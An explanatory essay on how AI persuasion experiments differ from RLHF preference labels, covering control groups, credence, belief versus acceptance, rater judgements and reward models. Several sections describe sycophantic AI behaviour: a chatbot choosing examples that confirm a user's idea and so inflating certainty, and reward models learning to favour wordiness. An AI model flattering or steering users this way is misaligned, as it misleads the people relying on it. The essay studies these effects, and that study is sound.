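# Approving an AI response and adopting its claims: what persuasion studies and preference labels each measure

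## How a persuasion experiment and a preference label are made

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known with ChatGPT, trains AI systems on people's judgements of their output. Usually, raters, most of them paid workers, compare two replies to the same prompt and record which is better. That record is a preference label, and training uses many thousands of them. In a separate line of research, on AI persuasion, experimenters have people read a message written by a language model, or talk with the model, and measure whether the participants' opinions change.

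In both a persuasion experiment and preference labeling, a person reads something an AI wrote and then answers a question, but the question and nearly everything else about the setup differ. As an example for both, suppose someone asks a chatbot whether the government should ban smoking in all public places, and the chatbot answers that it should, with about two hundred words of reasons.

### The persuasion experiment

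Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, ran almost exactly this case. They had GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, write 50 messages of about 200 words in favour of a smoking ban. Then they recruited Americans online, 1,203 of whom ended up in the analysis, and took them through these steps:

1. Each participant answered five questions about a smoking ban on scales from 0 to 100. The average of the five was that person's level of support.
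2. The researchers assigned each participant at random to one of four groups. One group read a GPT-3 message, another a message by a layperson, and another a GPT-3 message that some other person had picked out of five. The control group read a text on an unrelated subject, such as the history of skiing.
3. Everyone answered the same five questions again.
4. The researchers compared the groups.

People who read a GPT-3 message were 3.62 points more supportive than the control group (95% confidence interval 1.92 to 5.32). The laypeople's messages had a similar effect, 3.36 points.

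The comparison in step 4 is a regression, which for one message group and the control group comes down to

$$\text{support after} = a + b \cdot \text{message} + c \cdot \text{support before} + \text{error},$$

where "message" is 1 for people who read the persuasive text and 0 for the control group. The number *b* is the effect. A cruder calculation gives the idea. If the readers of the message rose from 50 to 55 on average and the control group rose from 50 to 51.4 (invented figures), the message gets credit for 3.6 points and not for the whole 5.

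Control group participants may change their answers about smoking even though they read about skiing. People's answers vary from one time to the next, and answering five questions about smoking may make them think about it. The study's design can also shift answers. Bai and colleagues excluded anyone who started above 95, because such people had almost no room to rise. But someone whose usual answer is around 96 stays in the study if she happens to answer 92 that day, and her second answer will tend to be higher whatever she reads in between. Random assignment spreads such people roughly equally across the groups, along with all other differences between participants, including unmeasured ones. Subtracting the control group's change then removes the change that the groups have in common.

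An experiment with a control group doesn't have to measure people's views beforehand. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a survey of this research, describes an experiment with propaganda articles in which 43.5% of people agreed with an article's thesis after reading GPT-3's version of it. That figure means little without the control group, in which 24.4% agreed without reading any article. Measuring views beforehand mainly makes the estimate more precise, because it accounts for the large differences in people's initial views.

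The control group's activity should match the treatment in everything except the persuasion. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), controls watched a thirty-second video on an unrelated topic. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a test of chatbots from four companies, some controls saw a blank page. Neither is much like a conversation. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a chatbot tried to get people to sign petitions, and controls used the same chat window to talk about something like recycling or artificial sweeteners. Controls in *DeliberationBench* (2026) also talked with the chatbot, in their case about travel, because six of the study's twelve policy topics concerned relations between people and chatbots, and merely chatting with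 one could teach a participant something relevant.

A participant who has just read a message arguing for a smoking ban can guess what the researchers hope to see and may answer accordingly. Psychologists call this a demand effect. Subtracting the control group's result does not remove it, because participants in that group read about skiing and get no such hint. Bai and colleagues cite research that found demand effects to be unusual in online survey experiments, but they leave the question open for further study.

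An immediate measurement alone cannot distinguish a lasting change of belief from a temporary one, so some researchers contact the same people weeks later and repeat the questions without the message. Few studies do this, according to Noels and colleagues. In the best-known example in their survey, people discussed a conspiracy theory they believed in with GPT-4. Their belief fell by about 20%, and the reduction was still there 10 days and 2 months later. Other experimenters, who waited a month or five weeks, also found that at least part of the change had lasted. A shift that lasts two months is less likely to come from politeness towards a researcher or from a phrase still fresh in memory.

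### Beliefs and attitudes

The smoking study measured support for a policy. Support is an attitude, a favourable or unfavourable evaluation of something. A belief, by contrast, is something a person accepts as true, such as the claim that smoking bans reduce heart attacks. Evidence can show that a belief is false, but two people who agree on every fact about smoking can still want different laws.

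A persuasive message usually contains both sorts of material, and a reader may accept one without the other. One reader may accept the claim about heart attacks but still oppose the ban because she cares more about personal freedom. Another may become more favorable to the ban because the message reminded him of a relative's illness, without learning any new facts. The 3.62 points are compatible with either case or a mixture, so they do not show which of the message's claims readers came to accept.

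In one case from Noels and colleagues' survey, participants believed less firmly that meat is necessary or natural after a conversation with a language model about eating meat. Their view that it is nice, which is closer to a liking than to a factual claim, did not change. Experiments on politics mostly report attitudes. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a large experiment, also reports attitudes, using the same 0–100 scale before and after. Experiments on conspiracy theories and false rumours mostly report beliefs.

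### The preference label

Now the same prompt goes to a rater. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from the chip company NVIDIA, is an unusually open example of the procedure. It includes 40,476 comparisons by more than 6,400 raters, published together with the written guideline. A question about a smoking ban could well appear in such a collection. The guideline has raters skip requests for medical, legal or financial advice and for unsafe content, among others, but it doesn't exclude policy questions.

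Two different language models each write a reply. Reply A might argue for the ban at length and with figures, while reply B reaches the same conclusion in three sentences. Under the guideline, the rater scores each reply from 1 to 5 on correctness and completeness, coherence and clarity, complexity of language, verbosity, and overall helpfulness. Raters may look up facts with a search engine but may not use AI tools. The rater then chooses a label from six options, running from −3 (A is much better) to +3 (B is much better), and justifies the choice in 10 to 50 words. The scale has no zero, so a rater who finds the two replies equally good must still favor one, unless they declare neither reply valid.

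Three to five raters judge each pair independently. Wang and colleagues average the three judgements closest to each other and round the result. If those three differ by more than two steps, they drop the pair, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that a rater missed something important. They publish pairs that average to zero but don't train on them. These are sensible precautions against careless work, but they presumably also remove some comparisons on which thoughtful people disagree, especially those about contested policy questions.

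*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) points out that a preference label marks a reply only as better than the alternative on the screen, and that both may be wrong. A rater may also reward confidence in a wrong answer, a weakness that the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists alongside time pressure and ambiguous instructions.

### From labels to a reward model, and from there to the chatbot

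People cannot judge every reply a model writes during training, so developers use the labels to train a second model, called the reward model. It takes a prompt and a reply and outputs a single number, the score. The reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced so that it outputs a number instead of a next word.

The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, a standard model of paired comparisons. If reply A has score $r_A$ and reply B has score $r_B$, the probability that a rater chooses A is

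$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. Suppose the long reply scores 2.5 and the short one 1.5. The difference is 1, and $1/(1 + e^{-1})$ is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that raters will choose the long reply about 73% of the time. With equal scores the prediction is 50%, and with a difference of 2 it is 88%. Scores of 102.5 and 101.5 would also give 73%, because only the difference matters. A single score therefore has no meaning on its own, unlike a rating of "60 out of 100 in favour of the ban".

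Training uses this formula to infer scores from the raters' choices. The reward model starts with poor scores, and for each labelled pair the training program computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. If the rater chose the long reply, the penalty in the example is 0.31. If she chose the short one, it is 1.31, and the program adjusts the model more strongly, raising the short reply's score and lowering the long one's. Over many pairs, the scores settle at the values that best predict the choices. Developers usually discard the strength of the preference at this stage, so "slightly better" and "much better" count the same, though Lambert describes attempts to use it.

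In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's account of the models that preceded ChatGPT, about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine replies to each prompt. Ranking nine replies gives 36 pairwise comparisons, so this small group produced many comparisons from about 33,000 prompts.

The last stage needs no new labels. The language model receives a prompt, writes a reply, and gets the reward model's score for it. A training algorithm then changes the language model so that replies with high scores become more likely. OpenAI's researchers used about 31,000 prompts for this. They also subtracted a penalty for straying from the model they had started with, so that for a reply *y* to a prompt *x* the quantity to maximise was

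$$r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to the reply, $\pi_{\text{start}}$ is the starting model's probability for the same reply, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Without this penalty, training can drift towards odd replies that the reward model overrates.

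The chatbot can therefore pick up any feature of replies that helps predict raters' choices. If raters tend to choose the longer of two replies, long replies score higher and the chatbot becomes wordier, even if no rater meant to reward length. Human labels are only part of what shapes today's chatbots. Lambert treats RLHF as one stage among several, and notes that AI systems now supply many of the preference labels and that the developers of the newest models have not made the proportion public.

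### The two procedures side by side

| | Persuasion experiment | Preference label |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How far do you support a smoking ban? | Which reply is better, and by how much? |
| When | Before and after reading, sometimes again weeks later | Once, after reading both replies |
| Of whom | Survey participants who do not know the study's design | Raters who work from a guideline |
| About what | The policy, or a claim about it | The replies |
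| Compared with | People who read or discussed something unrelated | Another reply to the same prompt |
| Result | An average shift, in points on a scale | A choice for each pair, later a score |

A woman who already supports the ban at 97 out of 100 is of no use to the smoking experiment, and Bai and colleagues would have excluded her, but as a rater she can compare the two replies as well as anyone. If each reply moves readers by 4 points relative to a control text, an experimenter would call the replies equally persuasive. Raters would still have to choose between them, and might choose the same one nearly every time.

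A preference label records one rater's judgment of one pair of responses, while a persuasion effect describes a group, because nobody can observe how a particular reader of the pro-ban message would have answered if she had read about skiing instead. Her own rise of 10 points might be due entirely to the message or entirely to random variation in her answers.

Treating labels as data about preferences also assumes that raters have preferences between the replies and that the task captures them. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, dispute this for questions about values, where they think raters often make up a judgement on the spot or answer without having one. When they removed the least consistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The raters were judging harm,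 not choosing between two replies, so the figure does not carry over directly to preference labels. Survey answers about policy have the same problem, and much of the evidence that Ghafouri and colleagues draw on comes from political surveys. But in an experiment with random assignment, arbitrary answers turn up equally in both groups and mostly just widen the margin of error, whereas preference labels have no control group to provide this protection.

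People nevertheless cite persuasion findings as evidence about what human feedback rewards. They argue that if a certain kind of message persuades people in experiments, raters will favour it, the reward model will learn to score it highly, and the chatbot will produce more of it. This assumes that people who are persuaded by a message will also choose it over another. Neither procedure tests that assumption, because the experiment doesn't record which reply participants thought was better, and the labelling form doesn't record the rater's own view of the ban. The inference holds only if the two measurements are connected, which has to be tested.

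## What it means to adopt a claim

The chatbot's reply about smoking might include the claim that smoking bans reduce heart attacks. A reader adopts this claim if, after reading the reply, she believes it and is more confident in it than she would have been without the reply.

### Credence after reading, and the change that reading caused

Philosophers measure confidence as credence, a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief explains the number through bets. Someone with a credence of 0.75 that a restaurant is open should pay at most 75 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the restaurant is open and nothing if it is closed.

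Suppose Ana and Ben both read the chatbot's reply, and neither one's credence in the claim that bans reduce heart attacks would have changed without it. Ana, a nurse who has long believed the claim, goes from 0.95 to 0.96. Ben goes from 0.20 to 0.45. Ana believes the claim firmly, but she did so before reading the reply, which barely raised her credence. Ben's credence rose 25 times as much, but he still thinks the claim is more likely false than true.

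If a researcher asks them afterwards whether the claim is true, Ana says yes and Ben says no. By the definition above, Ana has adopted the claim, though only narrowly, and Ben has not, even though the reply changed his belief far more than hers. A count of adopters would miss Ben's change, so it helps to report the size of the change as well. The average change alone doesn't show how many readers now believe the claim.

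The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) makes the same distinction for evidence. A person's total evidence is everything she has for and against a claim, and her credence should reflect it. Incremental evidence is what one new piece of information adds. People who confuse the two commit the base-rate fallacy. For example, they conclude that a patient has a rare disease because a reliable test came back positive, when the result may only have raised the probability from tiny to small. Anyone who concludes from Ben's 25-point rise that the reply convinced him makes a similar mistake.

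Percentage points are also not the only way to measure a change. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, and Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, has a simple form in odds:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence, if the claim is true})}{P(\text{evidence, if the claim is false})}.$$

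The fraction measures the strength of the evidence and does not include what the reader believed beforehand. Ana's odds go from 19 to 24, a factor of about 1.3, and Ben's from 0.25 to 0.82, a factor of about 3.3, so Ben moved further by this measure too. But if Ana had gone from 0.95 to 0.99, her odds would have risen from 19 to 99. That is a factor of 5.2, which is more than Ben's, although she would have moved only 4 points. Evidence of that strength would have taken Ben from 0.20 to 0.57. A scale in points therefore makes changes look small in people who already believe something firmly, because they are near the end of the scale.

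It is less clear how high a credence must be to count as belief. A common-sense threshold is 0.5, but the entry on belief gives a case that is hard to reconcile with any threshold. A woman with one ticket in a large, fair lottery may have a credence of 0.9999 that she will lose and still regard the matter as open, yet flatly believe, with a lower credence, that her son is at school. Researchers have to pick a threshold to count adopters, but not to measure how far credence moved.

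### Believing a claim and accepting it for a purpose

People also rely on claims they do not believe. L. Jonathan Cohen called this acceptance in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992). William Alston quotes his definitions in *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith*. Cohen defines believing something as being disposed to feel that it is true when one considers it. Accepting it means adopting a policy of relying on it as a premise when one reasons or makes decisions in some setting, even without any feeling that it is true.

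Unlike belief, acceptance is voluntary. Alston points out that he cannot simply decide to believe that a baseball team will win the pennant, though he can seek out favourable evidence and hope it convinces him. But the lawyer in Soter's *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief* can decide to accept that her client is innocent. She does so in the courtroom, for professional reasons, while believing on the evidence that he is guilty. At brunch with friends, she no longer accepts that he is innocent. Belief doesn't change with the setting in this way. Cohen also held that belief comes in degrees, from an inkling to certainty, while acceptance is all-or-nothing.

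A rater can be in much the same position as the lawyer. Suppose Clara is comparing two replies about a smoking ban, and both state that bans cut heart attacks by a fifth (an invented figure). She doubts it, and a quick search doesn't settle the matter. She still has to judge which reply is clearer and more complete, so she chooses to take the figure as given and picks the reply that makes better use of it. She wouldn't repeat the figure to a friend. Her credence in it may not have changed at all, in which case she has not adopted the claim. Another rater who believed the figure could have picked the same reply and given the same reason.

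Whether Clara accepted the figure in the philosophers' sense depends on how strictly one uses the word. Her case fits Michael Bratman's view in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context* (1992) that practical pressure can make it reasonable to accept something in one context and not in another. But Bratman distinguishes acceptance from mere supposition and pretence, and Alston likewise thinks that accepting a claim takes a more positive attitude than using it as a working hypothesis. For example, a football captain who must place his defenders before the next play can act on a guess about that play without accepting the guess. Clara can accept or assume the figure without believing it. She has probably accepted it if she defends it in her written justification, but has assumed it if she only sets her doubts aside.

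Clara's behaviour during the task would not reveal whether she believes the claim or only accepts it. Alston says that someone who believes a claim will tend to affirm it when asked, feel it to be so when she thinks about it, draw conclusions from it, use it as a premise, act on it, and be surprised to learn that it is false. He finds all of these in acceptance too, often in a weaker form, except the feeling that the claim is so. But acceptance can be limited to a context, so asking her in a different setting can reveal which it is. Soter thinks that a person who accepts something against her beliefs keeps those beliefs but blocks their usual effects on her reasoning and action, much as people can hold back the effects of an emotion. If Soter is right, Clara still doubts the claim when she closes the form, and a later question could bring out that doubt.

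Some philosophers distinguish acceptance from belief less sharply. *Believing, Accepting, and Holding True* argues that acceptance differs from belief but rests on it, and is therefore a species of belief. Clara's willingness to grant the figure might then show that she found it at least plausible, and she would presumably have refused to grant that bans abolish heart attacks. Alston also says that people cannot accept just anything. But Clara adopts the figure only if the reply makes her more confident in it, and finding it plausible beforehand doesn't show that it did.

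A person can also believe something without accepting it. The Stanford entry on belief repeats Bratman's example of someone who believes that a ladder is stable but will not rely on it until he has checked, because a fall would be serious. Similarly, a conscientious rater may believe a claim but not rely on it until she has found a source for it.

### Which claim, and on which side

The reply on smoking might claim that bans reduce heart attacks, that they protect children, that restaurants lose no business, and that the government should introduce a ban. Ben could become more confident that bans reduce heart attacks, ignore the claim about children, reject the one about restaurants, and still oppose a ban. A researcher who asked only about the ban would find that he had not adopted the response's view, while one who asked only about heart attacks would find that he had moved toward it. Whether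 Ben adopted the response is therefore not well defined until the researcher specifies a claim.

Even for a single claim, a reader may misunderstand which side the response is on. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, measured how often this happens. They recruited 320 Americans online, 304 of whom ended up in the analysis, and gave each of them 24 statements, half of them factual claims and half opinions from a debate forum on Reddit. For every statement, participants

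1. marked on a slider from 0 to 100 how probable they thought it was, or how far they agreed with it (the slider did not allow 50, so they had to lean one way),
2. read a response from an AI,
3. indicated which side they thought the AI was on, and
4. marked the slider again, with their earlier answer visible on it.

On factual claims, the AI was always right, though participants did not know that. On opinions, it supported the participant's view half the time and opposed it the other half. The researchers also varied how detailed the responses were and how confident they sounded.

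To score the answers, they subtracted 50, so that negative numbers mean disbelief or disagreement. If $x_i$ is the initial answer, $x_p$ the answer after the response, and $a$ is 1 when the AI supports the statement and −1 when it opposes it, then

$$\text{belief shift} = a \cdot (x_p - x_i).$$

A positive shift is a move towards the AI's side. If the AI supported the claim about heart attacks, Ben's move from 20 to 45 would be a shift of 25, and Ana's move from 95 to 96 would be a shift of 1. The other measure, a belief switch, occurs only when someone crosses the midpoint, which neither Ana nor Ben does.

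Wu and colleagues then sorted every answer into five categories, once by the AI's actual side and once by the side the participant thought it was on.

| Category | What the participant did | By the AI's actual stance | By its perceived stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip | Crossed over to the AI's side | 21.0% | 23.6% |
| Reinforcement | Already agreed with the AI and grew firmer | 28.7% | 32.6% |
| Weakening | Still disagreed, but less strongly | 9.0% | 9.6% |
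| Unchanged | Gave the same answer again | 22.1% | about 22% |
| Deviation | Moved away from the AI's side | 19.3% | 12.2% |

Almost a fifth of the answers moved away from the AI's actual stance, but participants had misread that stance in 9.8% of trials. They moved away from it 75% of the time when they had misread it, compared with 13% when they had read it correctly, so misreadings account for nearly two in five of the moves away. Many of the people who misread the stance and moved away from it were probably moving towards what they thought the AI had said, so they adopted a claim that the response did not make.

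The remaining 12.2%, which moved away from the AI, are harder to explain. These deviations were more common after hesitant responses, and Wu and colleagues suggest that expressions of uncertainty may have reduced trust in the AI. Some people may also have placed the slider a little differently the second time. Any such random variation would also account for some of the answers that moved towards the AI. Every trial included an AI response, so there was no control group to show how much of the movement in any category would have happened anyway.

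### Growing firmer in a view already held

Someone's credence in a claim might rise from 0.70 to 0.90 after she reads a response that agrees with her. She has adopted the claim in the sense used here, because she now holds it more firmly. A measure of conversion would not count this change, because it includes only people who switch sides.

In Wu and colleagues' data, this was the most common outcome. The AI agreed with the participant's initial view in about 57% of trials, so participants grew firmer in roughly half of the trials in which it agreed with them and changed sides in roughly half of those in which it didn't. The effect of tone also depended on the measure. Very confident responses moved people 13.2 points towards the AI's side on average, compared with 10.6 for hesitant ones, but they did not significantly increase the number of people who switched, so a researcher who counted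 only switches would have missed the difference.

Good evidence can reasonably make people more certain of what they already believe. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show how certainty can also rise without good evidence. They consider a person who reasons perfectly by Bayes' theorem and asks a chatbot for examples to test an idea. A sycophantic chatbot chooses examples that fit the idea the user has just mentioned, whereas an unbiased one would draw them from the world as it is. The user doesn't know the examples were chosen this way and treats them as independent evidence.

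Suppose a user wants to find a rule for sequences of three numbers and considers two rules equally likely: "even numbers that go up by two" and "any three even numbers". The broader rule is correct. In this invented example, a third of all examples go up by two, as 8-10-12 does, under the broader rule, and all of them do under the narrow rule. An example like 8-10-12 is therefore three times as probable if the narrow rule is true, so it triples the odds of that rule.

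A user who proposes the narrow rule to a sycophantic chatbot gets 8-10-12 and then two more sequences like it. Her credence in the narrow rule rises from 0.50 to 0.75, 0.90 and 0.96. She has made no mistake in her reasoning, but the examples gave her no evidence, because she would have received the same ones whichever rule was true. An unbiased chatbot would have shown her something like 2-8-14 two times out of three, and one such sequence would have refuted her rule.

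Batista and Griffiths also prove that a population of such users makes no progress on average. In the example, half the users propose the narrow rule, and after one response their credence in it is 0.75. The other half propose the broader rule and get examples that fit that one. A third of them happen to see a sequence that goes up by two and move to 0.75, and the rest drop to 0, for an average of 0.25. Over everyone the average is still 0.50. In their notation, where $h$ is a rule, $d_0$ the data the user started with and $d_1$ the chatbot's example,

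$$\mathbb{E}\left[p(h \mid d_0, d_1)\right] = p(h \mid d_0).$$

An experimenter who measured only average belief in the narrow rule would conclude that the chatbot had no effect, even though it had made many users more certain.

In one experiment, 557 people tried to work out a rule for number sequences with OpenAI's GPT-5.1. They saw the sequence 2-4-6, guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be correct. The AI then presented another sequence, and they guessed and rated again, for three rounds in all. The rule was that all three numbers must be even. When the researchers had told the AI to confirm participants' guesses, 8.4% found the rule, and average confidence rose by 9.5 points. With the ordinary chatbot, which had no instructions about which sequences to choose, 5.9% found it, and confidence rose by 5.4 points. With random sequences of even numbers, 29.5%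 found it, and confidence fell by 56.8 points.

The contrast between the ordinary chatbot and the random sequences is large and fits the analysis well. But participants stated a new guess in every round, and the change in confidence is the difference between their ratings of the first and last guesses. For anyone who revised their guess, this does not measure a change in credence about one claim. The guesses were also only seconds old when the AI responded, whereas people bring political and moral views to a chatbot after holding them for years. Batista and Griffiths note that the effect could be weaker or stronger for such views, but they cite experiments by Rathje and colleagues in which brief conversations with sycophantic AI made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain.

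The experiment also complicates the idea of adopting a claim that a response makes. The AI could present 8-10-12 without asserting that the numbers must go up by two. The response made the participant surer of that claim, but she had supplied it herself, so a list of the response's statements would leave it out.

### The objection that participants are only complying

All of these measurements rely on self-report, so demand effects can distort them. A participant may move the slider only to please the researchers, without changing her belief, much as Clara goes along with a claim for the sake of the task.

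Compliance can produce a false result only if participants guess the hypothesis, want to confirm it, and know which answer would do so. *Can Humans Detect AI? (2026)*, which reviews this literature, cites work by Corneille and Lush showing that people who know the hypothesis don't always change their behaviour. It also describes a test by Mummolo and Peterson with more than 12,000 participants, in which telling people the hypothesis did not alter the effects. That is reassuring about survey experiments in general, but less so about an experiment whose purpose is obvious, because telling participants what they have already guessed can hardly change their answers. An experiment that asks people to mark their view on a slider before and after an argument may well be such a case.

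Paying participants for accuracy gives them a reason to report what they really think. Wu and colleagues paid a bonus of up to $1.60 for correct answers on the factual claims. Participants moved 15.4 points towards the AI's side on those claims, compared with 10.9 on opinions, which have no correct answer. Factual claims and opinions differ in too many other ways to attribute the gap to the bonus, but the movement on factual claims is hard to dismiss as politeness.

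A more common reply to the objection is that some effects last, as in the conspiracy conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue (2026)* followed up with its participants in September 2026. The AI's effect on attitudes was still statistically significant, but only 14% of it remained, and the human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect.

The 14% of the effect that lasted is unlikely to be mere compliance, although a few participants may have remembered their earlier answers and wanted to be consistent. The 86% that disappeared could include both polite answers, which would vanish once the occasion had passed, and real changes of mind, which would fade as people forgot the arguments or heard others. Its disappearance therefore doesn't show that this part of the effect was never real.

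Other researchers look at what people do. In the same project, participants talked with an AI or a professional canvasser and could then donate real money, which costs them something, unlike moving a slider. The AI brought in more donations, but about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, people who had talked with a persuasive chatbot were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a petition than the control group.

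A signature is weak evidence that someone's beliefs changed. The petition researchers compared 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type in one study and eight persuasion strategies in another, and found that the effects on attitudes and behaviour were uncorrelated. How much participants learned was strongly associated with changes in their attitudes but not in their behaviour. People can sign because someone asked them to or because signing takes little effort, without becoming surer of the petition's claims, and they can also become convinced and not sign. The signatures show that the chatbot influenced more than answers on a slider, but they cannot confirm that those answers were sincere.

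## What it means to approve a response

A person approves a response if she judges it good, or better than another response to the same prompt. Suppose a response claims that smoking bans reduce heart attacks. If Ben adopts the claim, he changes his mind about smoking bans. If Clara approves the response, she is judging a piece of writing, and she can find it good or bad for reasons unrelated to heart attacks, such as its length, its tone or how useful it is to the user.

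A person can approve a reply without comparing it to another, as when a user clicks a thumbs-up button or a rater gives it 4 out of 5. Developers usually ask for comparisons, though, because separate scores distinguish poorly between similar replies. *TaP* (2025) describes a way to produce preference data with language models as judges. In preliminary tests, the judges often gave similar replies the same score, so the developers had them compare pairs instead, although that costs more. Human raters using a five-point scale presumably produce many ties too.

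### The grounds of approval

Suppose Clara prefers reply A about the smoking ban to reply B. She might prefer it because its figures are correct, it covers the effects on restaurants as well as on health, it keeps to the two hundred words the user asked for, it is easier to follow, it doesn't lecture smokers, or it supports a ban and so does she. To judge the figures, she needs a view on whether they are true. Whether she agrees with A depends on what she thought about bans before she read the replies, and this is the reason that worries people who study sycophancy. She could prefer A for its length, clarity or tone whatever she believes.

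An ordinary label doesn't record any of this. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* gives the example of someone picking mushrooms, who may choose one for its colour and shape and not care about its weight. The choice alone doesn't reveal that, so the paper proposes also asking people which features mattered to them.

Other researchers try to work out raters' reasons afterwards. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) uses a language model to guess which features led raters to each choice. The features fall under five headings: style, tone, harmlessness, background knowledge and informativeness. Style, for example, covers clarity, conciseness, format, vividness and consistency. Correctness is not a heading, and nobody checked the guesses with the raters when they chose.

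*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) used a statistical method to break replies down into features that people can describe in words, without a preset list, and to find which ones predict raters' choices. A small number of features accounted for most of the predictable pattern across seven datasets. In an earlier version of this work, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, one predictive feature was the use of several paragraphs with headers. But a feature that predicts choices is not necessarily the reason for them. Replies with headers may also be more complete, and raters may care about that.

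*What's In My Human Feedback?* also distinguishes the preferences a dataset can measure from those its raters express. If both replies support a smoking ban, Clara's label cannot show whether she favors replies that agree with her, even if she strongly does. Her preference would be undetectable in a dataset made up of such pairs.

People can justify a choice they never made, so the written justifications that Wang and colleagues collected with each label may not show why people chose as they did. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wenbin Wu (2026) had 50 people compare pairs of AI replies and explain their choices. Four times per participant, the explanation page showed the reply they had rejected under a heading that said they had selected it. Participants failed to report the swap in 91% of the 200 cases. One of them had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised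 the other reply as specific and accurate, although it said that Lucifer is a planet.

This result makes justifications weak evidence of why someone chose a reply. It gives much less reason to think that the participants had no preference when they chose. After the swap, they could no longer see the two replies side by side, and replies to the same question are easy to mix up from memory. Some may have noticed the swap without objecting, since 40% showed some form of awareness of it during or after the study. Some of the explanations also fitted the reply the person had originally chosen, which suggests they remembered something about it.

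### Approval without adoption, and adoption without approval

Some responses make no claim that a reader could adopt. If a user asks for a limerick about a lighthouse keeper, Clara can compare two responses and prefer the one that scans better. Code is less clear-cut, because a reply that contains a program implies that the program works. But Clara can run both programs and choose the one that gives the right output. She then believes that it works because she tested it, and she would believe this without any assurance from the reply.

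In other cases the response makes claims, but Clara's opinion of them is irrelevant to the task. Suppose she opposes a smoking ban, and a student preparing for a debate has asked for the best case in favour of one. Reply A offers two weak arguments and then changes the subject to personal freedom. Reply B is well organised, answers the obvious objections and argues for the ban throughout. Clara chooses B because it is what the student asked for, and she opposes the ban as firmly as before. If she had chosen A because she preferred its conclusion, she would have been judging its position instead of how well it met the student's request.

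A rater may also choose a reply when she believes neither. If a user asks what year Ireland banned smoking in workplaces and the replies give 2002 and 1994, a rater who knows it was 2004 may choose 2002 because it is closer. Unless the form lets her reject both replies, as Wang and colleagues' guideline does, her label looks the same as the label for choosing a true answer over a false one.

A reply can also lose even though the rater believes every word of it. Reply A might correctly explain how smoke affects the heart but insult the user for asking, or take nine paragraphs to answer a yes-or-no question. Clara could reasonably prefer a short, polite reply that leaves out the explanation. Suppose reading A raised her credence that bans reduce heart attacks from 0.40 to 0.85. She has then adopted A's claim, even though her label favors the other reply.

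Even when a rater adopts a claim and approves the reply that makes it, adopting the claim may not have affected her label. If both replies state that bans reduce heart attacks, she may come to believe it from reading either one, and the claim gives her no reason to prefer one reply over the other.

These cases show that approval and adoption can occur separately, but not how often they do. When a factual question has a clear answer, a careful rater will usually mark down a reply she thinks is false, so approval and adoption should often occur together. Under Wang and colleagues' guideline, raters score correctness and overall helpfulness separately, so a reply can do well on one and badly on the other.

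### Liking a reply, following a guideline and serving the user

A rater who calls one reply better may mean that she likes it more, that it meets the guideline better, or that it would be more useful to the person who asked. Suppose a man wants help to stop smoking and mentions that he abandoned two earlier attempts because all the advice overwhelmed him. One reply is funny and chatty but has little substance. Another lists every known method with its success rate. A third suggests one thing to do tomorrow morning. The rater might enjoy the funny reply most, and the list would rate highest under a guideline that stresses completeness, but the single suggestion would probably help the man most.

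Guidelines cannot fully settle which of these the rater judges, because raters must interpret the terms. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Each rater might apply her own reading consistently, and developers would then mistake disagreement about the word for disagreement about the replies.

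Judging what would serve the user also requires a prediction, which depends on beliefs about matters outside the text. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a related effect for a simulated self-driving car. Participants compared pairs of driving videos, and the researchers influenced what some of them believed the car could do. Those beliefs significantly affected which driving they preferred. A rater can change her verdict without changing her idea of good driving, because a manoeuvre that is sensible for a capable driver may be reckless for a poor one.

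Some raters answer according to what they think the AI should learn. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, cite experiments by Treiman and colleagues in which people changed their answers when they believed the answers would train an AI system. Sometimes they overrode their own judgement to teach it a norm they thought it should have.

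Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested whether the wording of the question changes the labels, using routes in a simple computer game instead of text. Participants learned that a delivery vehicle loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. Participants then compared pairs of short route sections.

Suppose two sections have three moves each (an invented example). Section A picks up two coins but leads away from the destination, so it scores −3 + 2 = −1. Section B heads straight for the destination and collects nothing, so it scores −3. A is ahead by 2 points so far, but it leaves the vehicle six moves further from the destination than B does. Those extra moves will subtract 6 points later, so B is the better decision by 4 points.

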